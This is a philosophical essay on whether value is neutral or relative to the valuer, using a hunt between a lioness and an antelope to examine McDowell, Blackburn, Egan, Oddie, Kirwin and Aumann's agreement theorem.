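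Some moral disagreements may be like this. Bergqvist (2018), in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism*, discusses the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that people may disagree about a moral question because each has a different vision of the world, in which facts and values can't be neatly separated. In Murdoch's best-known example, a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish looks at her again, more fairly, and finds her spontaneous and youthful. The woman hasn't learned any new measurable fact, but Murdoch thinks she now sees her daughter-in-law more accurately. A realist could say that the lioness or the antelope is misled in a similar way, even though they agree about the wind and the distance. But people who disagree about the daughter-in-law can't settle the matter by looking at her in better light.

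### Values as colours

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), John McDowell argued that values are real in much the same way as colours. Since John Locke, philosophers have distinguished primary qualities, such as shape, from secondary qualities, such as colour, which things have because of how they affect perceivers. On this view, being red is being disposed to look red to normal perceivers in normal light. *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008) gives a more general definition, on which a thing has a property of this kind when it has some other property that causes us to respond to it in a characteristic way. For example, a tomato is red because something about its skin causes it to look red to us.

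McDowell was replying to J. L. Mackie, who held that values seem to be part of the world but aren't. *ジョン・マクダウェル「価値と二次性質」*, Sasaki's Japanese guide to McDowell's essay, explains that McDowell thought Mackie had overlooked an ambiguity in "objective". It can mean that we can understand a property without mentioning perceivers, which is true of shape but not of colour, or that a property is there to be perceived and the perceiver hasn't made it up. Colours are objective in this second sense, since we can't decide to see a tomato as green, and McDowell thinks values can be too.

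But McDowell thinks values differ from colours. In *Response to Dan López de Sa*, McDowell (2006) repeats the original essay's point that colours elicit responses while values merit them. His example is fear. An antelope might bolt from a lioness or from a plastic bag, but only the lioness merits its fear. If we explain the antelope's fear only by its causes, we can't say that it makes sense in one case and not in the other. McDowell argues that this gives us a reason to believe that some things really do merit fear, and that the same goes for values.

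Some people also object to the comparison, either because they think values are too unlike colours or because they think it relies on a mistaken theory of colour. Millgram, in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, points out that we can change a thing's colour by painting over it, and suggests that if values were secondary qualities, we should be able to change them in a similar way. It is hard to think of anything that would do this to cruelty. A flattering description might lead people to approve of a cruel act, but we would say that it had hidden the cruelty, not removed it. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, doubt that even colours are dispositions to produce experiences, and think the idea seems plausible mainly because of a mistaken picture of perception.

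In *Red, Riotous and Wrong*, McCauley (2007) answers another of Millgram's objections. A joke is no longer funny the hundredth time we hear it, and if wrongness depended on our responses in the same way, a hundredth holocaust would not be wrong once people had become used to holocausts. McCauley replies that, on the theory, only the reactions of people with a well-developed moral sensibility count, and a virtuous person would still be horrified. This is a good reply, but we then have to make moral judgements to decide whose responses count, whereas we can decide who has normal colour vision without making any.

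Even if only some creatures can perceive value, it does not follow that they create it. Bergqvist argues that value could exist independently of anyone's actual perspective even if it is always, in some sense, value for us. Someone who believes in neutral value can therefore accept much of what McDowell says about the sensibility we need to recognise it.

### Blackburn's differences

Simon Blackburn's reply, *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value*, appeared in the same collection as McDowell's essay. Kodama's *サイモン・ブラックバーン「錯誤と価値の現象」* sets out six differences that Blackburn finds between moral properties and secondary qualities.

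Suppose everyone's vision changed, so that whatever now looks blue looked red. Blackburn thinks there would be no blue things. But if everyone came to think it permissible to torment animals, it would not become permissible, and people would have become worse. McDowell can reply, as Lewis could, by defining both colours and values in terms of our responses as we actually are. The things that are now blue would then still be blue after the change, and tormenting animals would still be wrong. McDowell adds that "as we are" includes whatever capacities we need to recognise value. If people lost those capacities, that would not show that values are unreal, just as people losing their colour vision would not show that colours are unreal.

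The reply removes this difference, at least for imaginary people. As with Lewis's theory, it helps less with actual people who respond differently from one another. McDowell can say that only some of their responses are merited, but he thinks colours don't involve merit. Blackburn explains the same conviction without a property of wrongness. He thinks that when we say bear-baiting would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it, we are expressing opposition to it because of what the bear suffers, whatever people feel about it.

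Blackburn also observes that someone could call roses red all their life without suspecting that the colour depends on the roses' other features. But anyone who thought that one person could be good and another bad when they were otherwise exactly alike would have misunderstood what goodness is. This difference between colour and value is real, but it doesn't count against McDowell's view. If a thing merits a response, it must do so because of what it is like, so we should expect its value to depend on its other features.

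Another difference is that we often call things good *as* something. An order might be good as the act of a commander and bad as the act of a father, whereas a rose isn't red as one thing and green as another. This difference is less convincing, because the meaning of a colour word can also depend on what it describes. White wine is yellow, and red hair is closer to orange. Also, some judgements of value don't need such a qualification. Someone who says it is good that the antelope got away needn't mean that it was good as an escape.

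You can see that a carpet is red and not care, but Blackburn thinks nobody could see that an act was wrong and not care at all. McDowell agrees that recognising a value is connected to being moved by it. Mackie had found it unintelligible that something in the world could have a claim on our motives, and López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, argues that McDowell can't both answer Mackie and secure realism. McDowell replies that values need only move people who recognise them, with exceptions such as weakness of will. Colours and moral properties therefore differ in this way too, but McDowell has built the difference into his theory by making the relevant response one of being moved for a reason. The harder case for both Blackburn and McDowell is a sadist who knows that an act is cruel and does it for that reason.

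Moral practices also vary more with people's way of life than colour vision does, and people keep disputing moral claims but rarely dispute colours. Secondary qualities can vary a good deal too, as the taste of PTC does, but tasters and non-tasters have nothing to argue about once they know about the gene. McDowell accepts that values are more contested but denies that this makes them relative, and the difference doesn't refute him. Two people who disagree might both be blameless because the truth is beyond their reach, or because one of them can't see, through no fault of their own, that the other's argument is good. Our only reason for accepting that neither the lioness nor the antelope is mistaken may be that we wouldn't blame either of them.

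Blackburn's most serious point is that we detect defects in colour vision differently from supposed defects in perceiving value. Scientists can discover that someone is colour-blind by showing that he can't distinguish two lights that other people can, without first deciding what colour the lights really are. Psychologists can discover that someone feels no sympathy for people in pain, but to call this a kind of blindness, they have to assume that pain merits sympathy. Sasaki similarly questions whether McDowell has any way to check that an evaluative outlook is working properly. McDowell answers that we can criticise parts of our outlook from within it and change it by argument. That may work for someone whose values conflict with one another, but two people with opposed and equally coherent outlooks could each use this method and conclude that the other was blind, so McDowell's answer doesn't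 remove the difference between colour and value.

Blackburn also thinks McDowell explains too little. We can explain why people agree about shapes by how shapes affect them, and why they agree about red by how normal people see things in good light. We can't explain agreement about values in either way, and if we ask why we think happiness is good, being told that it is good doesn't help much. McDowell could reply that this does help someone who wants to know whether the belief makes sense rather than where it came from. Kodama thinks the objection isn't decisive, because Blackburn relies on a narrow idea of explanation and doesn't examine the distinction between primary and secondary qualities that divides the two sides. But a relativist can accept Blackburn's explanation of where our responses come from and still ask why one set should count as the correct one.

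### When the judge's own response counts

In Andy Egan's relativist version of the dispositional theory, the response that counts is the judge's own. Egan is interested in views on which people are mostly right about a subject even though they think very different things about it (*What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, 2021). Lewis's theory makes this difficult, because if people's dispositions differ, either nothing is a value or people talk past one another.

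Egan avoids this choice by changing what a value judgement is about. When the lioness judges that a catch would be good, she attributes to herself the property of being disposed to value a catch. When the antelope judges that it wouldn't be good, he denies that he has that property. She accepts what he rejects, so they have a subject in common, but each can be right about themselves. Egan (2009), in *Projectivism Without Error*, explores a related idea about perception, that some of the features we perceive in things come from us and we needn't be mistaken in perceiving them. The bitterness of PTC is a good candidate for such a feature.

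It isn't clear that Egan has restored the disagreement. Cullity's card players can also consider the same property, having the draw pile on one's left, which one of them has and the other doesn't. Egan's answer, developed for disputes about taste, is that people who argue usually assume they are alike in the relevant way, so they expect at most one of them to be right. This suits arguments about films, but like Lewis's theory it gives the wrong result for people who go on disagreeing about cruelty after they discover how different they are. McDowell can explain their continued disagreement because he thinks a person can have the wrong dispositions, whereas on Egan's theory a person can only be wrong about which dispositions they have.

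### Exchanging places

The lioness and the antelope agree about everything that either of them could measure, so the hunt as it stands isn't a case of perceptual error. Their difference isn't only one of location either, because the lioness would still want a catch if they exchanged places on the plain. Similarly, when tennis players change ends during a match, the player who had the sun in her eyes gets a better view of the ball, but neither player starts hoping that the other will win.

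The difference between Cullity's two parents is more like a difference in position. If you were my daughter's parent and I were your son's, you would have reason to celebrate her job and I would have reason to be disappointed for him. Other people can confirm this by imagining themselves in either position, much as they could confirm that the moon looks small from where I am standing. The difference between hunter and hunted is partly like this too. A lioness chased by a man with a rifle would want to get away for much the same reason as an antelope chased by a lioness. But an antelope that chased another antelope would have no use for a catch, because antelopes eat grass. This part of the difference is more like the difference over PTC, except that it depends on teeth and stomachs rather than taste receptors.

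A difference in constitution still doesn't explain why their aims are opposed. Two lionesses with the same needs may want the same carcass. Each wants to have it *herself*, as each tennis player wants the medal, and would still want this if they exchanged places. A taster, by contrast, can find PTC bitter without needing anyone else to find it tasteless or stopping them from doing so.

We could try exchanging everything, including the animals' bodies, memories and desires. Whoever took the lioness's place would then want a catch, and whoever took the antelope's would want to escape. But this describes the same hunt again, and it is hard to say what has been exchanged. Sen's umbrella raises the same problem. If a position includes a creature's desires, anyone in that position would want what the creature wants, but this doesn't show whether position explains the desire.

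A single account can accommodate observers who differ in position or constitution, without anyone having to see or taste differently. One description of the solar system predicts what both the astronaut and people on the ground see, and one account of TAS2R38 predicts who will taste PTC. A zoologist can likewise describe both rankings of the hunt and explain why each animal has the one it does. But the animals' aims still conflict by the test of joint satisfaction. People who saw different colours in the dress had no such conflict, even before they learned its actual colour, because neither group needed the dress to change.

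Sen says that combining views from different positions is like combining individual preferences into a social choice. He describes two ways to do this in ethics. One is to look for terms that everyone involved could accept, an approach he finds in different forms in John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon. The other, Adam Smith's, is to ask what a sympathetic but impartial spectator would decide after considering every position. The antelope could hardly accept being eaten, and the lioness could not accept starving. The spectator could still choose between them, but would again have to weigh a life against a meal. Observations of the moon from enough different places leave only one plausible answer about its size, whereas the animals' rankings leave open whether a catch is better, an escape is better, or there is no answer. Sen accepts that there may be no answer when we try to combine different views.

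## Desires as appearances of one value from different positions

If value is neutral and it is fitting to prefer whichever outcome is better, it seems that all fitting preferences must match. If a catch is better than an escape, the antelope should prefer to be caught. If the two are equally good, the antelope and its predator should both be indifferent. A tennis player whose victory would be no better than her opponent's shouldn't mind who wins. Cullity avoids these results by letting what is fitting depend on who is responding. Graham Oddie, who treats desires as experiences of value, tries to explain why what is fitting should depend on the responder.

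Oddie imagines two conservationists. Erin, who grew up watching egrets in some wetlands, leaves a well-paid job at a hedge fund to fight its plan to build on them. Tammy sells real estate ten thousand miles away and sends her spare money to protect the takahe, a rare New Zealand bird. Egrets have plenty of other habitats, so the takahe's survival probably matters more. If everyone should prefer the better outcome, Erin should apparently go back to the fund, let it destroy the wetlands and send her pay to New Zealand, which Oddie finds close to absurd.

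Some pairs of outcomes may leave people free to prefer either. This is plausible when two ecosystems are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. But it doesn't help Erin if the takahe's survival really is better, and everyone would still have to be indifferent between two ecosystems that are exactly equal.

### Desire as a kind of seeming

Oddie's own solution relies on a theory of desire, which he defends in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, edited by Lauria and Deonna (2017). He argues that to desire something is for it to seem good to you, and to prefer one thing to another is for the first to seem better. He calls these seemings value appearances and distinguishes them from beliefs. Just as a white rose looks pink through tinted glasses even to someone who knows it is white, another drink can seem good to someone who believes it would be bad.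 People can also believe on a critic's word that a film is good without feeling drawn to see it.

One of Oddie's arguments concerns a man called Radioman. A demon has put a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on every radio within reach. He doesn't like the sound and gets no satisfaction from turning the radios on. If desires were only dispositions to act, he would want the radios to be on, but he says he doesn't. Radiowoman does the same thing because a playing radio seems good to her. Oddie thinks only Radiowoman has a desire, and that it makes her behaviour intelligible. It needn't give her a good reason, though. If she learned that a demon had planted the desire, she would have no more reason to trust it than to trust a visual illusion.

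Oddie also argues that we need evidence about value. Logic alone can't tell us that pleasure is better than pain. But if something seems good, that is some evidence that it is, and desires are seemings that we have all the time. Oddie admits that this argument isn't decisive, because emotions might provide the evidence instead.

The chapter's main argument starts from the idea, which Cullity also uses, that good things are those it is fitting to favour. If desire is the fitting response to good things, and a response is fitting when it represents its object accurately, then desires must represent their objects as good.

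Oddie points out that his theory of desire is compatible with value realism, with the view that value depends entirely on desires, and with the view that nothing is good and every desire is an illusion. So the theory doesn't show that value is neutral, but someone who already thinks it is can use the theory to explain why people's desires differ.

Alex Gregory, who thinks that desires are beliefs about what we have reason to do, objects that appearances don't respond to evidence as desires do. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, illustrates the objection with a cup of coffee. I want one, but stop wanting it when I remember that it would be my third before noon and realise that it would make me feel sick. By contrast, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after I have measured them and found them equal. McCormack replies that a desire depends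 on how we already think of its object. Once I think of the coffee as something that will make me sick, it may no longer seem good. This reply fits the hunt example, because new facts would change the animals' desires only by changing what they take a catch to involve, and they already agree about that.

### Nearer goods

If two objects are the same size, and Dom stands near one while Eric stands near the other, the nearer object will look larger to each of them. Neither misperceives anything. Oddie thinks desires have perspective too. Some things are closer to us than others in what he calls value space, and it is fitting for us to desire them more.

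Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally severe pain, and there is only one dose of morphine. If the two pains are equally bad, and you should prefer one outcome to another only when it is better, you should be indifferent about who gets the dose. But Oddie thinks it is fitting for you to want your daughter to get it, because her pain is closer to you. He doesn't think you should believe her pain is worse or be indifferent to the stranger's.

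Oddie argues that closeness matters for more than breaking ties. It would be strange, he says, if closeness could justify a preference between two equally bad pains but counted for nothing as soon as the stranger's pain became very slightly worse. So he thinks people can fittingly prefer the worse of two outcomes, at least when the difference is small.

He admits that "distance" is partly a metaphor here. We can measure how far away a tree is without considering how large it looks, but we have no similar way to measure how close another person's good is to us. Closeness in value also needn't be mutual, unlike physical distance. A fan may care deeply about a singer who has never heard of her.

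We also act on the two kinds of appearance differently. If you want the larger of two cakes, you allow for distance instead of taking the nearer one just because it looks larger. A parent who gives the morphine to her daughter doesn't allow for distance, and Oddie doesn't think she has to. He holds that if it is fitting for her to be more strongly moved by what is close to her, nobody can fittingly criticise her for acting on it. But the comparison with vision doesn't support this step. It might explain why the daughter's pain seems worse to the parent, but not why she is permitted to act as if it were worse when she knows it isn't.

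### The hunt with weights

An illustration with invented numbers shows how distance might explain the hunt. Suppose that the lioness's meal has a neutral value of 10, and that the antelope's life also has a neutral value of 10. This assumes a common scale for meals and lives, which the animals' own scores did not supply. Each animal gives its own good a weight of 1 and the other's good a weight of 0.2. A catch provides the meal and costs the life, so we can score it against an escape as follows:

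- for the lioness, (1 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = +8
- for the antelope, (0.2 × 10) − (1 × 10) = −8

The animals agree about what the meal and the life are worth, but they rank the outcomes in opposite orders. If the weights are fitting, neither animal is mistaken, and value is still neutral. A realist can therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument from opposed aims, which says that at least one of them would be mistaken if goodness were neutral.

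Distance doesn't excuse every preference, though. In the table, the meal's value stays at 10 and the weights stay the same, while the value of the antelope's life increases.

| Value of the life | Neutral value of a catch | Lioness's score | Antelope's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +8 | −8 |
| 40 | −30 | +2 | −38 |
| 60 | −50 | −2 | −58 |

The lioness can fittingly prefer a catch as long as the antelope's life is worth less than 50, which is the value of the meal divided by the weight she gives to the antelope's good. If the life is worth 40, her preference is fitting even though a catch is worse overall. But a life worth 60 outweighs the meal even from her position, so if she still prefers a catch, her desire misrepresents what is at stake.

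But this limit depends on the weight. If she gave the antelope's good a weight of 0.1, the limit would be 100, and a catch would score +4 for her even when the life was worth 60. With a small enough weight, we could excuse her preference however much the life was worth. In vision, an object's width and distance determine how wide it looks, so nobody has to decide how wide it *ought* to look. But someone who says that 0.2 is a fitting weight and 0.01 would be callous is making a further judgement about how much the lioness should care about the antelope.

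Changing the weights can't turn a good thing into a bad one. If something has a neutral value of v, its weighted value is w × v, which has the same sign as v as long as w is positive. A pain worth −10 scores −2 at a weight of 0.2 and −0.01 at 0.001, but no positive weight brings it to zero. A catch can score above zero for one animal and below zero for the other only because it combines something good with something bad. If the animals considered the antelope's death apart from the meal, neither could fittingly count it as good. That seems right for the lioness, who would be just as happy with a fresh carcass. But distance can't explain why someone would want another person to suffer for its own sake, like the man in Russell's example. Oddie would have to say that the suffering seems good to this man and that he is wrong.

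### Envy and malice

Someone might desire suffering without it seeming good to them. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Chappell doubts that desiring something is the same as experiencing it as good, and gives examples of each without the other. In *Othello*, Iago sees the goodness in other people's lives and hates them for it. Satan, in *Paradise Lost*, seems to desire evil as evil. Oddie accepts that Satan can desire what he believes to be evil, but thinks that desiring what he experiences as evil would be close to a contradiction, unless he was in conflict with himself. Chappell finds this description awkward and suggests that Oddie make the weaker claim that desiring something is *typically* experiencing it as good, with pure malice and envy as exceptions.

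Limiting the claim to typical desires would make the theory more plausible, but it would also weaken desires as evidence. If every desire is an appearance of value, we can learn even from a distorted one how something seems from a certain position. If only typical desires are, we must first work out whether a desire is typical. Someone who doubts that the lioness sees any goodness in a catch could say that hunger is another exception.

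### Accurate appearance or illusion?

Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, is sympathetic to the idea that we desire things as good, but disagrees with Oddie about partial attitudes, such as people's special concern for themselves. Hazlett concludes that these attitudes are a kind of illusion because they don't correspond to what is good absolutely. According to Gregory's (2026) review of the 2024 book *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, Hazlett still holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good.

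On a view like this, when you want your daughter to have the morphine, her relief seems better to you than the stranger's would be, and this appearance is false. That needn't be a criticism of you, since people with normal eyesight see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. It also doesn't follow that you would be a better parent if you lost the illusion.

The dispute between Hazlett and Oddie depends on what your preference represents. If it represents your daughter's relief simply as better, it is inaccurate, because the two pains are equally bad. If it represents her relief as better *in relation to you*, it can be accurate, just as you can be right that a nearby tree takes up more of your view than a distant one. Oddie says we always perceive things as they stand in relation to us, which suggests he would choose the second answer. But then the desire presents a combination of neutral value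 and closeness, rather than neutral value alone.

Vision usually helps us tell size and distance apart. A person at the far end of a street looks like someone of ordinary height who is far away, rather than tiny. To work like vision, your preference would have to present the stranger's pain as equally bad but further away. Some feelings may do this, as when news of an earthquake abroad strikes us as both terrible and remote. But often we just care less, and have to remind ourselves that the suffering is as bad as it would be at home.

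### Reasons instead of goodness

Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, argue that we can't treat so many ordinary desires as illusions. If our experiences of squares represented triangles, nearly all of them would be inaccurate, which is a good reason to reject the proposal that they do. They conclude that a claim about what a kind of perception represents is plausible only if either such perceptions are accurate in people whose minds are working normally or we can explain the errors as we explain illusions. We can explain the error in the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example. On one explanation, the visual system treats one line as further away because lines with similar ends usually are further away in rooms and buildings. When two things take up the same space in our view, the further one is larger, so seeing that line as longer would usually be correct.

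They then consider Shelly, who is about to run in an Olympic 400-metre final. She and her rivals each want to win. If each runner's desire represents her own victory as good outright and the others' victories as not good, the desires can't all be accurate. But nothing is wrong with any of the runners. Their desires are also hard to explain as illusions, because a runner responds to thoughts of her own glory and future endorsements, which don't generally correlate with what is good outright.

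Desires might instead represent what is good *for* the person who has them. This suits Shelly, but not Kunal, who wants a friend of a friend to get a promotion that would do Kunal no good. Some desires could represent what is good outright, and others what is good for the person who has them. But Milona and Schroeder also describe Jasmine and Jacqueline, whose community doesn't have enough food for everyone during a harsh winter. Each wants her own family to be fed rather than the other's, which is neither a selfish desire nor an impartial one.

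Perhaps each woman's desire represents a weighted balance of what is good for everyone involved, with extra weight for her own family. Milona and Schroeder object that the weights would differ between people, and even for one person at different times, often without the person realising it. They think it would be very hard to describe such weights without being ad hoc, and hard to see how anyone could learn about value from desires that depended on them.

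Oddie could reply that the weights belong to the position from which a desire represents something, not to what it represents. The apparent size of a distant tower depends on its height and distance, but we see a tower, not a ratio of the two. This reply helps with the complaint that the contents of our desires would be too complicated, but it doesn't explain how we could learn from them, because we can't work out a tower's height from its apparent size unless we know how far away it is.

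The hunt has the same problem. Let M be the value of the meal and L the value of the antelope's life. If we know that each animal gives the other's good a weight of 0.2, the scores give us M − 0.2L = 8 and 0.2M − L = −8, so M and L must both be 10. But if we don't know the weights, the meal could be worth 12 and the life 20, with the antelope impartial, giving both goods a weight of 1. The lioness's score is then 12 − (0.2 × 20) = 8, and the antelope's is 12 − 20 = −8. These are the same scores as before, but a catch is now worse than an escape by 8 rather than equally good. A surveyor could measure the distance separately, but we have no separate measure of the weights.

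Milona and Schroeder conclude that desires, if they represent anything of this kind, represent reasons. If you want a coke and believe there is one in the fridge, you seem to have a reason to go there. It seems to Shelly that she has reasons to train hard and eat well, it seems to her rivals that they have the same kinds of reasons, and all of them are right. These appearances don't conflict because a reason is always a reason for someone to do something, whereas being good outright is a property of outcomes. Milona and Schroeder use the same idea to explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent two killings.

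On this account, the lioness could see a reason to stalk and the antelope a reason to run, and both could be right. This explains their actions better than their hopes. The favourite in the tennis final wants the sun to shine, but she doesn't believe that she could do anything to help bring this about. For Milona and Schroeder, a desire represents reasons for actions that would help to satisfy it, so it is unclear what her desire for sun represents. On Oddie's theory, the sun just seems good to her.

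Oddie also explains competition without appealing to distance. He suggests that what we desire, and what has value, may be a way of being rather than an outcome. On this view, two skiers who both want an Olympic gold medal want the same thing, to win it, and both desires are accurate if winning is a good way to be. This resembles Wyatt's test for disagreements of taste, which also leaves the person out of what is preferred.

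But a good way to be for you may conflict with a good outcome for everyone. Oddie imagines an asteroid that will destroy one of two inhabited planets. You live on one of them, and the other is slightly more valuable. On his theory, you can fittingly prefer to survive with your family and also fittingly prefer the outcome in which the other planet survives, but you can't have both. Oddie replies that on almost any theory of value we can't always have everything it is fitting to want, and that it doesn't seem irrational to prefer a great gain in your own life to a tiny gain for the world. On this account, both preferences are fitting without any appeal to distance, but you still have to decide how much the outcome for everyone should count against your own survival.

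### Seeing different goods

Many differences in what people value don't involve competition. One person likes peanut-butter-cup ice cream and another likes vanilla, and even many realists think the value in such cases comes from the person's liking. Kirwin (2023) says in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that Thomas Nagel thought one would have to be "dotty" to locate this kind of value in the object itself. Kirwin argues that a realist can locate the value in the ice cream without saying that anyone who dislikes it is mistaken.

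Kirwin describes several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices some rare orchids, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they have different kinds of expertise, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin thinks people also have different kinds of expertise in value, which may come from their upbringing, their senses or chance. Someone who grew up with classical music may hear what is good in a quartet that does not move a blues fan. Parents have a special ability to see what is wonderful in their own children.

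On this view, both flavours of ice cream are good in different ways, and someone who prefers one needn't judge it better. Kirwin thinks that some such comparisons have no definite answer. Someone who dislikes peanut-butter-cup ice cream is missing something, as a colour-blind person is. But we don't call colour-blind people mistaken just because they can't see certain colours. They are mistaken only if they form false beliefs, for example that two different colours are the same.

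Kirwin can also explain some opposite reactions that distance can't. Kirwin thinks opera is both good and bad. Tolstoy was disgusted by the exhausted performers and the money spent on a production, and an opera lover may have to lose sight of these things to enjoy the music fully. The two could react to the same performance in opposite ways, each responding to something real. Tolstoy would still be wrong to conclude that opera has no value.

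Changes in taste often feel like discoveries. Kirwin used to find Rothko's paintings boring and later saw a depth in them that seemed to have been there all along. The ability to see such qualities can also fade, as Kirwin believes it did when crime dramas replaced art-house films after a day's work. A relativist can describe these experiences as changes in what a person is disposed to enjoy. Kirwin doesn't claim that only realists can explain them, and aims only to show that personal likings are compatible with realism.

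But expertise doesn't explain rivalry. Two tennis players may understand equally well what is good about winning a gold medal, and teaching each of them to see what the other sees wouldn't make them want the same result. Expertise also can't fully explain why you want your daughter to have the morphine. Suppose the other patient is a child you have taught for years and know as well as your own. You might see everything wonderful about both children and still want your daughter to have the dose. You want this partly because she is your daughter, and not only because of what being her parent enables you to see.

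### "Correct from here" and "good relative to me"

On the fittingness account, one outcome is better relative to you than another if it is fitting for you to prefer it. So if Oddie is right about the morphine, your daughter's relief is better relative to you than the stranger's. On this account, the ranking of outcomes that your preferences should follow, given your position, is the same as the ranking of how good those outcomes are relative to you.

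For Oddie, the ranking that is correct from your position results from neutral values and your closeness to the things that have them, just as the moon's apparent size results from its real size and its distance from you. A relativist who denies that there is neutral value thinks that only facts about each agent's standpoint explain the relative rankings. This relativist can say that another person's pain is good relative to a sadist, if the sadist's standpoint makes it so. Oddie can't, because no positive weight turns something bad into something good. Oddie also thinks it is false that your daughter's pain is worse than the stranger's, however fitting your preference is, while a relativist could say that it is true relative to your standpoint.

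The animals' preferences alone can't show which of them is right. The two scores could be the same whether the meal and the life were equally valuable, the life were worth much more, or neither had a neutral value. An impartial spectator who gave both animals' goods the same weight would share the neutral ranking. But we can't tell from a spectator's preference whether the weights are equal unless we already know what the meal and the life are worth. Even if we found an impartial spectator, a relativist could say that their ranking was correct only from a spectator's standpoint.

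## Whether disagreement about value gives a reason to reconsider

When two careful people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, each has a reason to check. At least one of them is wrong, and if they are equally good at arithmetic, neither can assume it is the other. Similarly, if the lioness and the antelope disagreed about the chance of a catch, each would have some evidence of having missed something. But when two parties only want different things, it isn't obvious that either has evidence of a mistake. So we can ask whether a difference over value gives each side a reason to reconsider, as a difference over a sum does.

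### Is the antelope's aversion evidence?

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the lioness thinks it is as likely as not that a catch would be worse overall than an escape. She sees that the antelope is desperate to get away, but he would be just as desperate if a catch were better overall. If she gives his desperation a probability of 0.99 in either case, her confidence that a catch would be worse stays at (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5.

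Suppose a zoologist with no stake in the hunt thinks that a catch would be worse. If the probability of the zoologist thinking this is 0.8 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, the lioness's confidence that it is true should rise from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.73. These numbers are invented, and the calculation applies only if there is a fact about which outcome is worse and zoologists are better than chance at detecting it.

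A realist can therefore say that the lioness has no reason to reconsider her ranking just because the antelope dislikes it. A realist who agrees with Oddie that desires are appearances of value may add that the antelope's aversion is evidence that his death would be bad. That evidence would matter to a lioness who had given his life no value, but it wouldn't show how his life compares with her meal.

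Even this narrower claim is doubtful, because natural selection would have produced antelopes that run from lions whether or not their deaths were bad. The realist philosopher David Enoch answers this kind of worry by arguing that survival really is good, and that natural selection favoured creatures that believed it was, so their beliefs tend to be true. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, object that if we would find a moral judgement plausible whether or not it was true, its plausibility can't indicate that it is true. The same objection applies if the lioness treats the antelope's aversion as evidence that its death is bad.

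A relativist can say that the antelope's aversion is good evidence of what is good relative to antelopes, which the lioness can accept without changing her mind. But if a second lioness with the same needs sniffed the antelope and walked away, the first would have a reason to wonder whether the meat was diseased. So relativists can accept that we can learn about value from people who disagree with us, but they must say that we learn what is good relative to us only from people who are like us in the relevant way or who know what we are like.

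### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they start with, and their posterior for an event is the probability they give it after learning something. Two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both people revise their probabilities by the standard rule, conditioning the prior on what they have learned, so they differ only in their information.

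Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails. The first now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

It isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. In another of Aumann's examples, adapted here to the hunt, two zoologists, Ann and Ben, agree that four situations, A to D, are equally likely. They also agree that the lioness will make a catch only in A and D. Ann can tell only whether they are in the first pair, A and B, or the second, C and D. Ben can tell only whether they are in D.

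| Actual situation | Will there be a catch? | Ann's probability of a catch | Ben's probability of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| D | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose they are in A. Ann knows that they are in A or B, so she knows that Ben's probability is 1/3. Ben knows that Ann's is 1/2, because it always is. They know each other's probabilities and still differ. But these probabilities aren't common knowledge, because Ben can't rule out C, and in C Ann wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

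If they talk, the difference disappears. When Ben says "1/3", Ann learns nothing new, but his answer publicly rules out D. If they were in C, Ann would then know there would be no catch, and her probability would fall to 0. When she says it is still 1/2, Ben can rule out C too, and his probability rises to 1/2.

To see why Ann and Ben must agree, take the smallest set of situations that they commonly know to include the actual one. Ann's information divides this set into groups. If her posterior for a catch is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *q*, in every group. The probability of a catch across the whole set is a weighted average of her probabilities in the groups, so it is also *q*. By the same reasoning, it equals Ben's posterior. Since they share a prior, the set has only one probability of a catch, so their posteriors must be the same.

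People who agree in this way may still have a lot to learn from each other. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) includes a case in which two people agree on a probability of 1/2 but would reach a different one if they pooled their information. For example, suppose I see one coin land and you see another. We each think the probability that the coins match is 1/2, and this is common knowledge, but if we told each other what we had seen, we would know whether they matched.

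Recent work makes the theorem easier to apply to real people, who rarely have perfect common knowledge. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) takes earlier results that replace knowledge with belief to at least degree *p* and extends them to other ways of measuring belief. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) also finds that the result is robust when common knowledge is only approximate.

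### Why preferences are different

Suppose Ann is fond of lions and hopes the lioness catches the antelope, while Ben is fond of antelopes and hopes it escapes. After talking, they agree that the chance of a catch is 1/2. They can also tell each other what they hope for, and their hopes can become common knowledge without becoming any more alike. The same is true of the scores that the lioness and the antelope give to a catch and an escape.

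Ann and Ben can agree to disagree about the expected value of the hunt because each is averaging a different set of scores for a catch and an escape. If they used the same scores, the theorem would rule this out. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* extends the theorem from probabilities to people's expectations of any quantity that varies from one situation to another, so it also covers scores that measure value.

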